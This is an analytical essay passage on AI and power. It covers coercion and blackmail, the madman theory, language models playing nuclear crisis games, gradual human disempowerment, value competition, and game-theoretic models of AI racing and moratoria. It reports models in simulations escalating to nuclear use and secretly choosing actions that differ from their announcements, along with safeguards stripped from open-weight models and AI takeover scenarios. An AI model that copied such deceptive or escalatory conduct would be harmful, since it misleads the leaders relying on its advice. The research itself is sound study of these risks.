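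The threat of retaliation deters blackmailers that have something to lose. A state has an army and cities that can be attacked, and even a hidden group must usually reveal something about itself to collect what it demands. People who don't mind dying are harder to deter, but they are also less likely to build lasting power. As a group gains land and wealth, it has more to lose. If the value it places on disaster falls from −10 to −100, its critical risk (the highest chance of disaster it will accept) drops from 9% to 1%. So blackmail might help a reckless group gain power but give it less leverage once it is powerful.

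Defences make a disaster less harmful to the target. Against engineered diseases, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect outbreaks. The table shows how the careful government's critical risk changes if it has defences, and if it suspects that the blackmailer will cause the disaster even after getting what it wants. These figures assume that standing firm successfully would end the threat.

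| Situation | Value of conceding | Value of disaster | Government's critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | −1,000 | 0.1% |
| Defences prevent 90% of the harm | 0 | −100 | 1% |
| 1% chance of disaster after conceding | −10 | −1,000 | 1.1% |
| 10% chance of disaster after conceding | −100 | −1,000 | 10.1% |

In the last case, the government would accept more risk than the callous group. A blackmailer must seem reckless enough to cause a disaster if the target refuses, but reliable enough not to cause one if the target complies.

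AI might also let careful governments make threats they would otherwise be unable to carry out. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe commitments that nobody could revoke, such as a country's promise to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating hurt the country itself. This is Ellsberg's first technique, and it could remove much of the callous group's advantage. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that people may find nuclear threats more credible when automated systems back them, because humans have less control.

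But blackmailers could use commitment technology too. If both sides irrevocably bound themselves to stand firm, neither could prevent the disaster. The advantage would go to whoever committed first and could prove it, so rivals could race to develop the technology.

### Whether a reputation for madness helps

US President Richard Nixon promoted the madman theory, the idea that leaders gain from seeming irrational. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* illustrates it with a game of chicken between a small car and a larger one. A sober driver in the small car would swerve, but a drunk one might keep going, forcing the other driver to swerve. A 2020 review of the evidence by the same writers found three recurring problems for leaders who tried this strategy.

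*Crazy like a Fox?*, the first test of the theory on a large sample of cases, used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. It found that such a reputation harms general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges before a crisis begins. Journalists may be more likely to call a leader mad after a conflict has started, which may explain part of the result.

A talk with almost the same title, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, explains why a reputation for madness can backfire. Such a reputation makes a leader's threats more credible but the leader's promises of peace less credible, especially if it is very strong, so an adversary has less reason to give in. The last two rows of the table show this problem.

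Some evidence is more favourable to the theory. *Madman or Mad Genius* reports five survey experiments in which perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign adversaries but did them significant harm at home, which could cancel out that advantage. Survey answers are an imperfect guide to what a government would do under a real threat, but experiments can isolate the effect of a reputation for madness better than historical records can.

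*A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses a mathematical model to argue that more powerful states make riskier demands and so become more likely to fail. They ask for less when they believe that a target is determined to resist, which makes success more likely. A callous group might also fail if confidence in its own threats led it to demand too much.

Overall, the evidence gives little support to the idea that seeming mad reliably helps people gain power. But it concerns national leaders, who have countries to lose and face domestic critics. It is much weaker evidence about a small group with a weapon of mass destruction, which might need to succeed only once.

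### AI as a strategist

AI could also help power-seekers who never threaten a disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine systems that work continuously, simulate thousands of strategies and predict how important people will behave. Such systems could play adversaries off against one another, find loopholes, or uncover compromising information for blackmail.

Playing rivals off against one another could be especially useful against an alliance. In the earlier example, six careful countries with 10% of world output each face a reckless country with 40%. If the reckless country offered two of them good trade deals to stay out of any sanctions, the remaining four would together have 40%, the same as the reckless country. An AI adviser could work out which two were easiest to tempt and what each would accept. Finding legal loopholes could matter just as much. The Outer Space Treaty, for example,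 has no rule for dividing up sunlight, and a skilled adviser might find many such gaps in other laws before anyone else did.

It is unclear whether threats would favour the most ruthless actors or those with the best AI. Ruthless actors can use every plan their AI finds, while more scrupulous actors must reject some. But better AI could offset this disadvantage. If an actor's scruples ruled out its best plan and the next best was 20% less effective, an AI whose plans were 25% more effective would make up the difference.

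Ruthless groups may also have worse AI advisers. AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, so a group that couldn't build its own AI might have to rely on a weaker open-weight model with the safeguards removed. A ruthless government that controlled a leading AI company would not have this problem, so it would have the advantages of both ruthlessness and better AI advice.

Targets can use AI too. A legislature could search its own laws for loopholes before passing them, and an alliance could check which members a rival was likely to approach. If everyone had equally good AI advisers, many tricks would fail because the target would anticipate them. The danger is greatest while one side has much better AI than the others, or when it can act on a loophole faster than a government can close it.

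Experiments suggest that cooperative AI can be easy to exploit. Payne describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous when their opponents were hostile. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. An AI adviser can avoid exploitation without being ruthless, as long as it responds when others betray it.

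### Language models in simulated crises

Payne's main experiment put three language models in charge of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further by accident.

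Threats seldom worked in these games. Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves, which included threats as well as attacks. They did so after 18% of the moves that used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

The results of games between different models were:

| Model | Games won | Typical behaviour |
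|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | Mostly kept its word at low stakes, then often went further than it had announced |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | Restrained without a deadline, but much more aggressive when facing defeat at one |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | Unpredictable at every level of conflict |

Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war on purpose, yet it won least often, in four of 12 games. This fits the evidence that seeming irrational is not a reliable strategy, but it is weak support, because a player with an even chance of winning each game would win four or fewer out of 12 about 19% of the time.

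The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two moves. This partly explains why GPT-5.2, which showed restraint in games without a deadline, lost all four that it played against other models. Payne's instructions also described one of the two fictional leaders as unpredictable, which probably encouraged some of the models' talk about madness. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to when a frightened human government would give in to blackmail.

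In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. A model that predicts rivals well in ordinary conditions may fail when a deadline changes their behaviour, so a leader who trusted its strategic advice because of its record could be caught off guard.

Language models have escalated in other simulations too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which all five models tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones. A 2025 study found similar results in 12 newer models.

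*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design with far more data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models recommended an action from a fixed list, with real countries as the decision-makers. The researchers asked each model every version of each question five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

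In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but only 1.9% of the time. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because his games gave each side many chances to escalate and an opponent that fought back.

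Seven of the eight models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that differences in advice between countries may be strategically appropriate, but their study cannot show whether they are. The models may also have learned to associate some countries with nuclear threats. If so, a government with a reckless reputation could get more reckless advice than a careful government in the same position.

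Small changes in the question can also change a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In Jensen's own study, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. A leader who asked the same model twice might be told to threaten a rival the first time and to back down the second, which would make it hard to keep any threat credible.

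## Whether competition pushes actors to hand decisions to AI and give up their values

Leaders who ask AI for advice in a crisis can still ignore it, but they may feel they have to follow it if rivals who let AI decide act faster and make fewer mistakes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this kind of pressure could lead companies, governments and producers of culture to replace people with AI, until people had almost no influence over any of them. This could happen without a sudden breakthrough and without any AI system trying to seize power.

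### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. People also do the work that economies and governments need. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers, and most customers get their money from working.

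AI could break this connection by doing almost all mental work better or more cheaply than people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. If AI could do that work too, companies would have less reason to pay people, who would then have less money to spend and so less influence over what companies produce.

A single company would find it hard to resist the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI. Suppose two wholesalers use the same AI to choose suppliers and set prices. One has managers approve every decision, and they can review 200 a day. The other lets the AI make 20,000 a day without approval. If the AI's decisions are usually good, the second wholesaler will react faster to shortages and win customers. The first could keep up by reviewing only one decision in a hundred, but its managers would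 then miss most of the rare mistakes, though they would still catch common ones.

Other pressures also favor replacing people with AI. A company can copy an AI worker as often as its computers allow, but a person needs years of training. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but few equivalent costs for AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer skilled people to compete with it.

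Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural ideas to living things that compete to spread. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

An early example of a persona spreading between AI models is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of text can now make another company's model behave the same way. But people wrote many of those stories, so Sydney is not yet a case of AI systems spreading an idea by themselves.

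Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people keep getting richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In their worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

### How a government could stop depending on its citizens

Governments have long needed their citizens to pay taxes, run the economy and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence was a major reason states became more responsive to their people. A state that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had to offer schools and political rights in return.

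In a hypothetical country, AI quadruples national income but takes over most jobs. The government taxes all income at 30%.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 400 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income of AI firms and other owners | 40 | 380 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 120 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |

Before automation, a general strike would cost the government most of its revenue because factories would stop, but after automation it would cost about 5%. If AI also replaced police officers and soldiers, the government would no longer have to worry about them refusing orders.

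The government could easily afford to look after its citizens, since replacing the 40 in lost wages would take only a third of its new revenue. But a rival government might spend that third on data centres and weapons instead, and grow faster. AI firms could also threaten to move to a country with lower taxes, or spend some of their profits on lobbying and winning over voters. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise this political spending, because it means people might not be able to use politics to protect their place in the economy. The firms' growing wealth would give them more political influence, which they could use to become richer still.

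A government that no longer needs its citizens might serve them anyway. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and decades of oil revenue have not changed that. Several Gulf monarchies also depend largely on oil revenue, and their citizens cannot vote out their rulers. Existing institutions therefore seem to matter at least as much as the source of revenue. But Norway still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, so its example is only partly reassuring about a country that could do without them.

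Some critics compare people in an automated economy to retirees, who live well without working because the law protects their savings. This comparison is a good reason to spread ownership of AI firms widely before wages fall. However, people's property would be safe only as long as the government protected it, and the government would no longer depend on most of the owners.

Other critics expect people to use AI to defend themselves. An AI that faithfully served its user could warn that a proposed law would eventually leave people powerless, but a leader who acted on the warning might lose power to one who ignored it. Kulveit and colleagues do not think faithful AI would be enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

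*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Progress might well be interrupted, because mass unemployment could lead voters to ban some uses of AI while their votes still count, or could reduce the consumer spending that helps pay for AI development.

There is also little sign so far that this process is happening at the scale Kulveit and colleagues fear. In the 2026 survey of executives described earlier, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firms. The argument is persuasive about the incentives governments and companies would have if they no longer needed people, but much less persuasive about how soon that could happen or whether people would allow it.

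### Which values could lose

People could lose their jobs to AI without losing control over what it does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this distinction in a July 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete with power. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work in service of the parents' values. AI could likewise do all the work in an economy and still work for people. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be uncompetitive almost everywhere, but he does not think human values must lose too.

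He separates several problems that people often confuse:

| What might fail to compete | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | AI guards a house better and more cheaply than a person | People own AI that works for them |
| AI that serves good values | It is easier to train AI to get clicks than to give good advice | Better ways to train AI |
| Restraint that every rival would prefer | Two countries build weapons that neither wants | An agreement between them |
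| Good values themselves | An actor that wants to enjoy its resources competes with one that wants only to expand | Preventing or limiting the more competitive values |

Carlsmith considers the last problem the hardest. His extreme case is a "locust", an actor that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would do that only if competition forced it to, because it would be wasting material for paperclips, and it would gladly sign an agreement to stop. A locust would refuse to sign because it wants to burn resources.

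No actor today values only growth, but competition could push actors in that direction. A company might start out wanting money to fund research and gradually come to value growth for its own sake. If this change made companies grow faster, selection would favour those that had made it.

Carlsmith is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and any mind that capable might be conscious. They might also form a varied and changing ecosystem instead of identical copies. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, and that the best futures would probably require limits on this kind of competition.

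### Whether patient actors could copy the winning strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) discusses the main reason for optimism, which is roughly that actors with good values need not be at a disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works best for their rivals. An actor that wants to create happy lives and one that wants paperclips both need energy, factories and security first. They can behave identically for centuries and differ only in how they finally use what they gain.

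The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, and the extra mark on the board would never hurt them.

This argument depends on patience. Suppose two actors start with equal stocks of machines, and each stock can produce enough new machines to double every year. One actor reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its output on things its people enjoy. The actor that spends has 37% of the combined stock after ten years and 7% after 50. If that actor had reinvested everything until growth reached its limits, it would still have half and could then spend it however it liked.

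Many good values do not allow that much patience. Unlike a locust, a government that cares about people alive today has to feed and protect them now, and they will not live to see a reward that comes in 500 years.

An actor's values may also stop it from copying the fastest way to grow, if that involves lying, stealing or making digital workers suffer. The same disadvantage slows careful actors during explosive growth. Copying a locust can be pointless too, because an actor that burned every galaxy to keep up would have nothing left for its own purposes.

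Threats and conflict also make it harder for a careful actor to compete, because it cannot copy the indifference that makes a callous group's threats believable without giving up its own values. In a war that destroys half of everything, an actor that cares about what is destroyed loses far more than its share of resources.

An AI that does exactly what its owner asks may also follow the owner's bad plan when a rival AI without human owners would have rejected it. The owner could instead tell the AI to gather money and influence and keep them under the owner's control. This would help only if the owner could tell whether the AI had obeyed. Actors that spend less time reflecting on their values could also seize resources while more thoughtful ones were still deciding what to do.

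Even perfect copying preserves an actor's share only if large and small actors can grow equally fast. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, the follower lost nearly all of its share only because it started smaller. A good actor that starts behind could therefore lose even if its values put it at no disadvantage.

These failures don't always favour bad actors. A dictator who needs to control every decision may be slower than a democracy, and a cruel group may find it hard to keep allies. Carlsmith also admits that his argument lets him choose the competitor. Some set of values would probably beat any other, but perhaps nobody will ever hold it. Locusts would be less dangerous if settled star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore a useful default for comparing patient actors that start equal, but a poor guide when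 only one of them has people to protect.

### Three ways to stop competition from deciding the future

Competition has transformed human life before without anyone choosing the result. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the spread of farming as an example. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen this change.

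Assadi calls such a future "evolutionary", meaning that competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Even if competition later stopped, it might already have changed what people or AI systems wanted, so their free choices would still reflect it. In one extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them do their jobs.

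An evolutionary future need not be bad, since long competition also produced much of what people value today. If competition permanently makes the future far worse than it could have been, the result is value erosion, a term Assadi credits to the researcher Allan Dafoe.

Any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government:** a single authority could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want.
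- **Strong coordination:** separate states could agree on such bans and enforce them together. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this on a small scale in the 1970s, when they limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and policed the system themselves.
- **Strong defensive advantage:** groups could live as they liked because stronger neighbours could not conquer them. Before farmers had ships that could reach the Andaman Islands, the sea protected the foragers who lived there.

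A world government would make it possible to choose the future, but it might choose badly, or break up after a million years and leave its successors to compete. Assadi also warns that it could become a global tyranny, which might be unusually stable because no rival could overtake it and no freer country would exist to show its rulers that a better way of life was possible. Carlsmith similarly worries about giving anyone enough power to stop locusts from arising.

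Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

For example, if these probabilities are 80%, 60% and 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 24%, assuming humanity survives and keeps control of AI. A 10% chance that it doesn't lowers the figure to 21.6%.

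The formula also assumes that competition always decides the future when all three conditions fail. That may be too strong, because people might be lucky, or might happen to want what competition produces. Moderate confidence in each condition is enough to make the danger small, although Assadi argues that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss it. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance of holding, even after the others have failed, gets a lower bound of only 0.8%. It matters most whether the failures would have a common cause. If distrust prevented both a world government and strong coordination, for example, one failure would make the other much more likely.

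Many practices survive today even though they seem to be competitive handicaps. Assadi mentions strict limits on nuclear power, though others would dispute that example. Such practices may survive partly because technology has changed too quickly for selection to remove them. For example, the best way to organise an army for one generation of weapons may be useless for the next.

Explosive growth may not speed up selection for every practice. If growth and technological change both became ten times faster, a practice that suited one kind of machine would have no more doublings in which to spread before it became obsolete than it has now. Selection would then speed up mainly for traits that help with almost any technology, such as reinvesting more or taking less care. Once technology stopped improving, selection could act on every other practice too.

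### Whether competition also creates cooperation

Competition can also reward kindness and trust, as Beren Millidge argued in a keynote at a December 2025 workshop on the world after AGI. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising in eating or resisting it, so its advantage shrinks. The same could happen among AI systems. If 90% of companies used the same AI to protect their computers, hackers would gain most by learning to defeat it, and companies with a different system would be safer.

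Millidge thinks human values are a product of competition. Evolution favoured affection and friendship because they helped people work together, and anger because it leads people to punish cheats. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as justice and duty, which help strangers cooperate. He suggests that competing AI systems might develop similar values.

AI systems might cooperate better than people. They could remember every past betrayal, share information directly and perhaps inspect one another's thoughts for signs of deception. They could also cooperate on a much larger scale. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would keep it, but an AI could send a copy of itself. Millidge recognises that this could lead to one enormous mind that controls everything, which would end the competition his argument relies on.

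His first condition for cooperative values to evolve is that many actors have roughly equal power. To see why this matters, suppose an actor gains 5 a year from trading with its neighbour, or could gain 8 a year by conquering it. As in the earlier war example, a yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth ten times its yearly amount today, so trade is worth 50 and conquest is worth 80 minus the cost of the war.

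| Neighbour's strength | Cost of war | Value of conquest | Value of trade | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 20 | 50 | Trade |
| Much weaker | 6 | 74 | 50 | Conquest |

A reader of Millidge's talk raised this objection, pointing out that people have cooperated mostly with others of similar power and have treated other animals far worse. Explosive growth makes the objection more serious, because a short lead could make actors who were once equals very unequal in power. Millidge had accepted in the talk that large gaps in power would make cooperation less valuable to the strongest actor, but he noted that being stronger than any one rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together. Weaker actors could still form a coalition, provided the strongest didn't bribe some of them to stay out.

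Another objection is that cooperation among AI systems might not include people. Companies can have good reputations and keep their contracts, but a world containing only companies would have nobody to benefit from this. And AI systems that cooperated only because it benefited them would stop as soon as it didn't, unlike friends who care about each other. Replying to critics, Millidge agreed that competition produces goodness only under some conditions, and that the resulting cooperation might leave people out.

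He has no firm solution, but he suggests giving as many AI systems as possible values that overlap with people's. If somebody then built a dangerous AI, the others would have a strong reason to unite against it. They would need to act before it became stronger than all of them combined, and they might have very little time if it grew quickly.

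## When rivals can restrain each other

Rivals with different values may still hold back if each expects to lose more than it gains from a race and thinks the others will hold back too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-maximising AI firms would slow down in this way without a government forcing them.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

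In the model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either firm is above it, they share a risk of disaster, which may grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

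A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. The growth rate is α − β if both race, and g(α − β) if both keep level with the threshold, which rises at the rate g. Fudenberg and Koh call keeping level with the threshold "pacing".

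Suppose both firms start at the threshold, discount future profits at the rate r, and face a constant hazard λ if they race. The hazard works like extra discounting, because later profits might never arrive. For each unit of current profit, the two paths are worth:

Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is therefore at least as good for both firms when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

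The right-hand side is the profit growth that firms give up by pacing. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2 a year, it equals 0.1 a year. When the hazard changes with distance from the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

A hazard of 0.1 a year is very high, amounting to a 63% chance of disaster within ten years. At any lower hazard, these firms would still prefer racing to pacing. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to everyone else.

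### Why firms can keep racing when both would rather pace

Firms may still race when this condition is met. If two firms are equally advanced and only one slows down, the other still pushes the frontier past the threshold at full speed. The slower firm loses profit without reducing the danger, so each firm races if it expects the other to race.

Constant racing is an equilibrium unless the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. Above that level, a firm with a small lead can gain by slowing to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up, even if the rival never slows down. The table shows the three possibilities when g = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3, which put the two limits at 0.1 and 0.25 a year.

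| Effective hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What firms might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Race; lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Pace; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle row, pacing is worth 25% more than racing to both firms, yet they could still race until a disaster stopped them. The range of hazards where this can happen is (1 − g)β wide, so it widens as a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits.

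Faster safety research lowers both limits. At g = 0.8 they fall to 0.04 and 0.1, so a hazard of 0.15 would rule out constant racing. The firms would gain less from racing because the safe pace would be almost as fast.

In the middle range, a simple threat can sustain pacing. Both firms pace until one goes faster, and then both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

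Agreement is harder if the firms have already passed the threshold, because they then have to stop and wait while the danger continues. With the numbers in the middle row, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about a year for safety to catch up. If safety needed longer than that, they would prefer to race.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI. A real safety threshold would also be much harder to see than the one in the model, so two companies could each believe they were respecting it while disagreeing about where it was. The model also has only two firms. Because the hazard depends on the most capable AI anywhere, a third firm that raced could make the other two firms' restraint useless.

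### Why secret progress makes pacing harder

A firm that can hide its progress has more to gain from breaking an agreement to slow down. If it secretly works at full speed for a year while its rival keeps to half speed, it gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. The rival can speed up when it finds out, but it can't close the gap, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

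Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, when the rival first sees it. Using the same numbers as before, their formula gives the longest delay at which joint pacing can survive:

| Effective hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 55 months |
| 0.25 or more | Pacing can survive any delay |

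Openness therefore matters most when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that unreleased models are harmless, but the attack on Hugging Face came from AI agents that OpenAI was still testing. Secret progress can create danger as well as an unfair lead.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but those teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to what their rivals do. When they find out that a race is close, they learn only that cutting corners might win it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so they gain less by cheating.

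A quick and reliable way for rivals to check whether each is keeping its promise could therefore help end a race. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) supports this with a model in which firms decide when to stop for good. A firm that outlasts its rival gains extra progress only until it learns that the rival has stopped, so it gains very little by holding out if it learns quickly.

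### When a state would accept a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say no state would keep to one, because each would gain by continuing while its rival stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins the race safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

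In this model, a "pause" means developing AI with the greatest possible care, and one of the two states still wins in the end. The results are therefore better evidence about agreements to be careful than about a permanent ban, under which neither state would win.

If both states make the same choice, the one that is ahead by Δ wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ measures uncertainty about the outcome. Racing against a state that pauses is like having an extra lead of 0.15. When σ = 0.1, this raises an even chance of winning to 82%.

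If p is a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1

and it prefers to pause even while its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − p) − 1

For two evenly matched states, these formulas give:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Smallest C for pausing if the rival pauses | Smallest C for pausing if the rival races |
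|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, they might do either. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust", because both states would rather pause together but each is afraid of pausing alone. This range corresponds to the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

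When one state is well ahead, it may also be the only one to pause. If the leader would win 88% of the time and the other values are as in the top row, then once C is above about 1.4, the leader pauses regardless of what its rival does. The weaker state keeps racing as long as C is below 3.6, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. A careful leader could therefore lose to a less careful rival, the kind of outcome that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse.

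More uncertainty makes pausing easier, because a burst of speed is less likely to decide who wins. If racing carried a 5% risk rather than 15%, and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, evenly matched states in the top row would need a C of at least 2.9 to pause together.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the loss of control as very harmful. They cite open letters, polls in which most Americans supported caution, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but we can infer little from it about whether the US or China would give up a lead. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

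### How much trust restraint requires

Leonard Dung, who also worked on the moratorium model, makes a broader case with another philosopher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma, which they think captures how supporters of racing see the world, and change the payoffs in three steps:

| What each state does | Supporters' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
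|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The winner of an AI race would probably not dominate, because its rival could steal its models, learn from their outputs or sabotage its data centres. A very fast intelligence explosion might create a larger lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. Cooperation would allow joint safety research and lower the risk of war.

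Even in the last column, a state does better by racing if its rival races, so before holding back it needs some confidence that the rival will too. If q is the chance of that, holding back is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one-third. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, q would have to be above two-thirds, and at 3 the state would have to be certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, but how confident a state must be depends heavily on the size of the benefits of cooperation, which are the least certain part of their case.

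They don't say what a state should do if it knows that its rival will race whatever happens. They think no state can know this, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. In July 2025 they also argued that states were not really racing, citing low government investment in frontier AI and the many models that anyone could download. This argument weakens as governments treat AI more like a contest for supremacy.

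### How long a pause could last

A state can be more confident in its rival's restraint if it would discover cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumed improving its AI while the leader waited, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

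The longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to catch up by cheating. Both countries continue to acquire chips even if they keep the agreement, so a country that cheats later has more computing power to do it with. The follower would need 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

In Gan's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and cheating without a response is worth 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance q of timely discovery satisfies

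2.5 ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2
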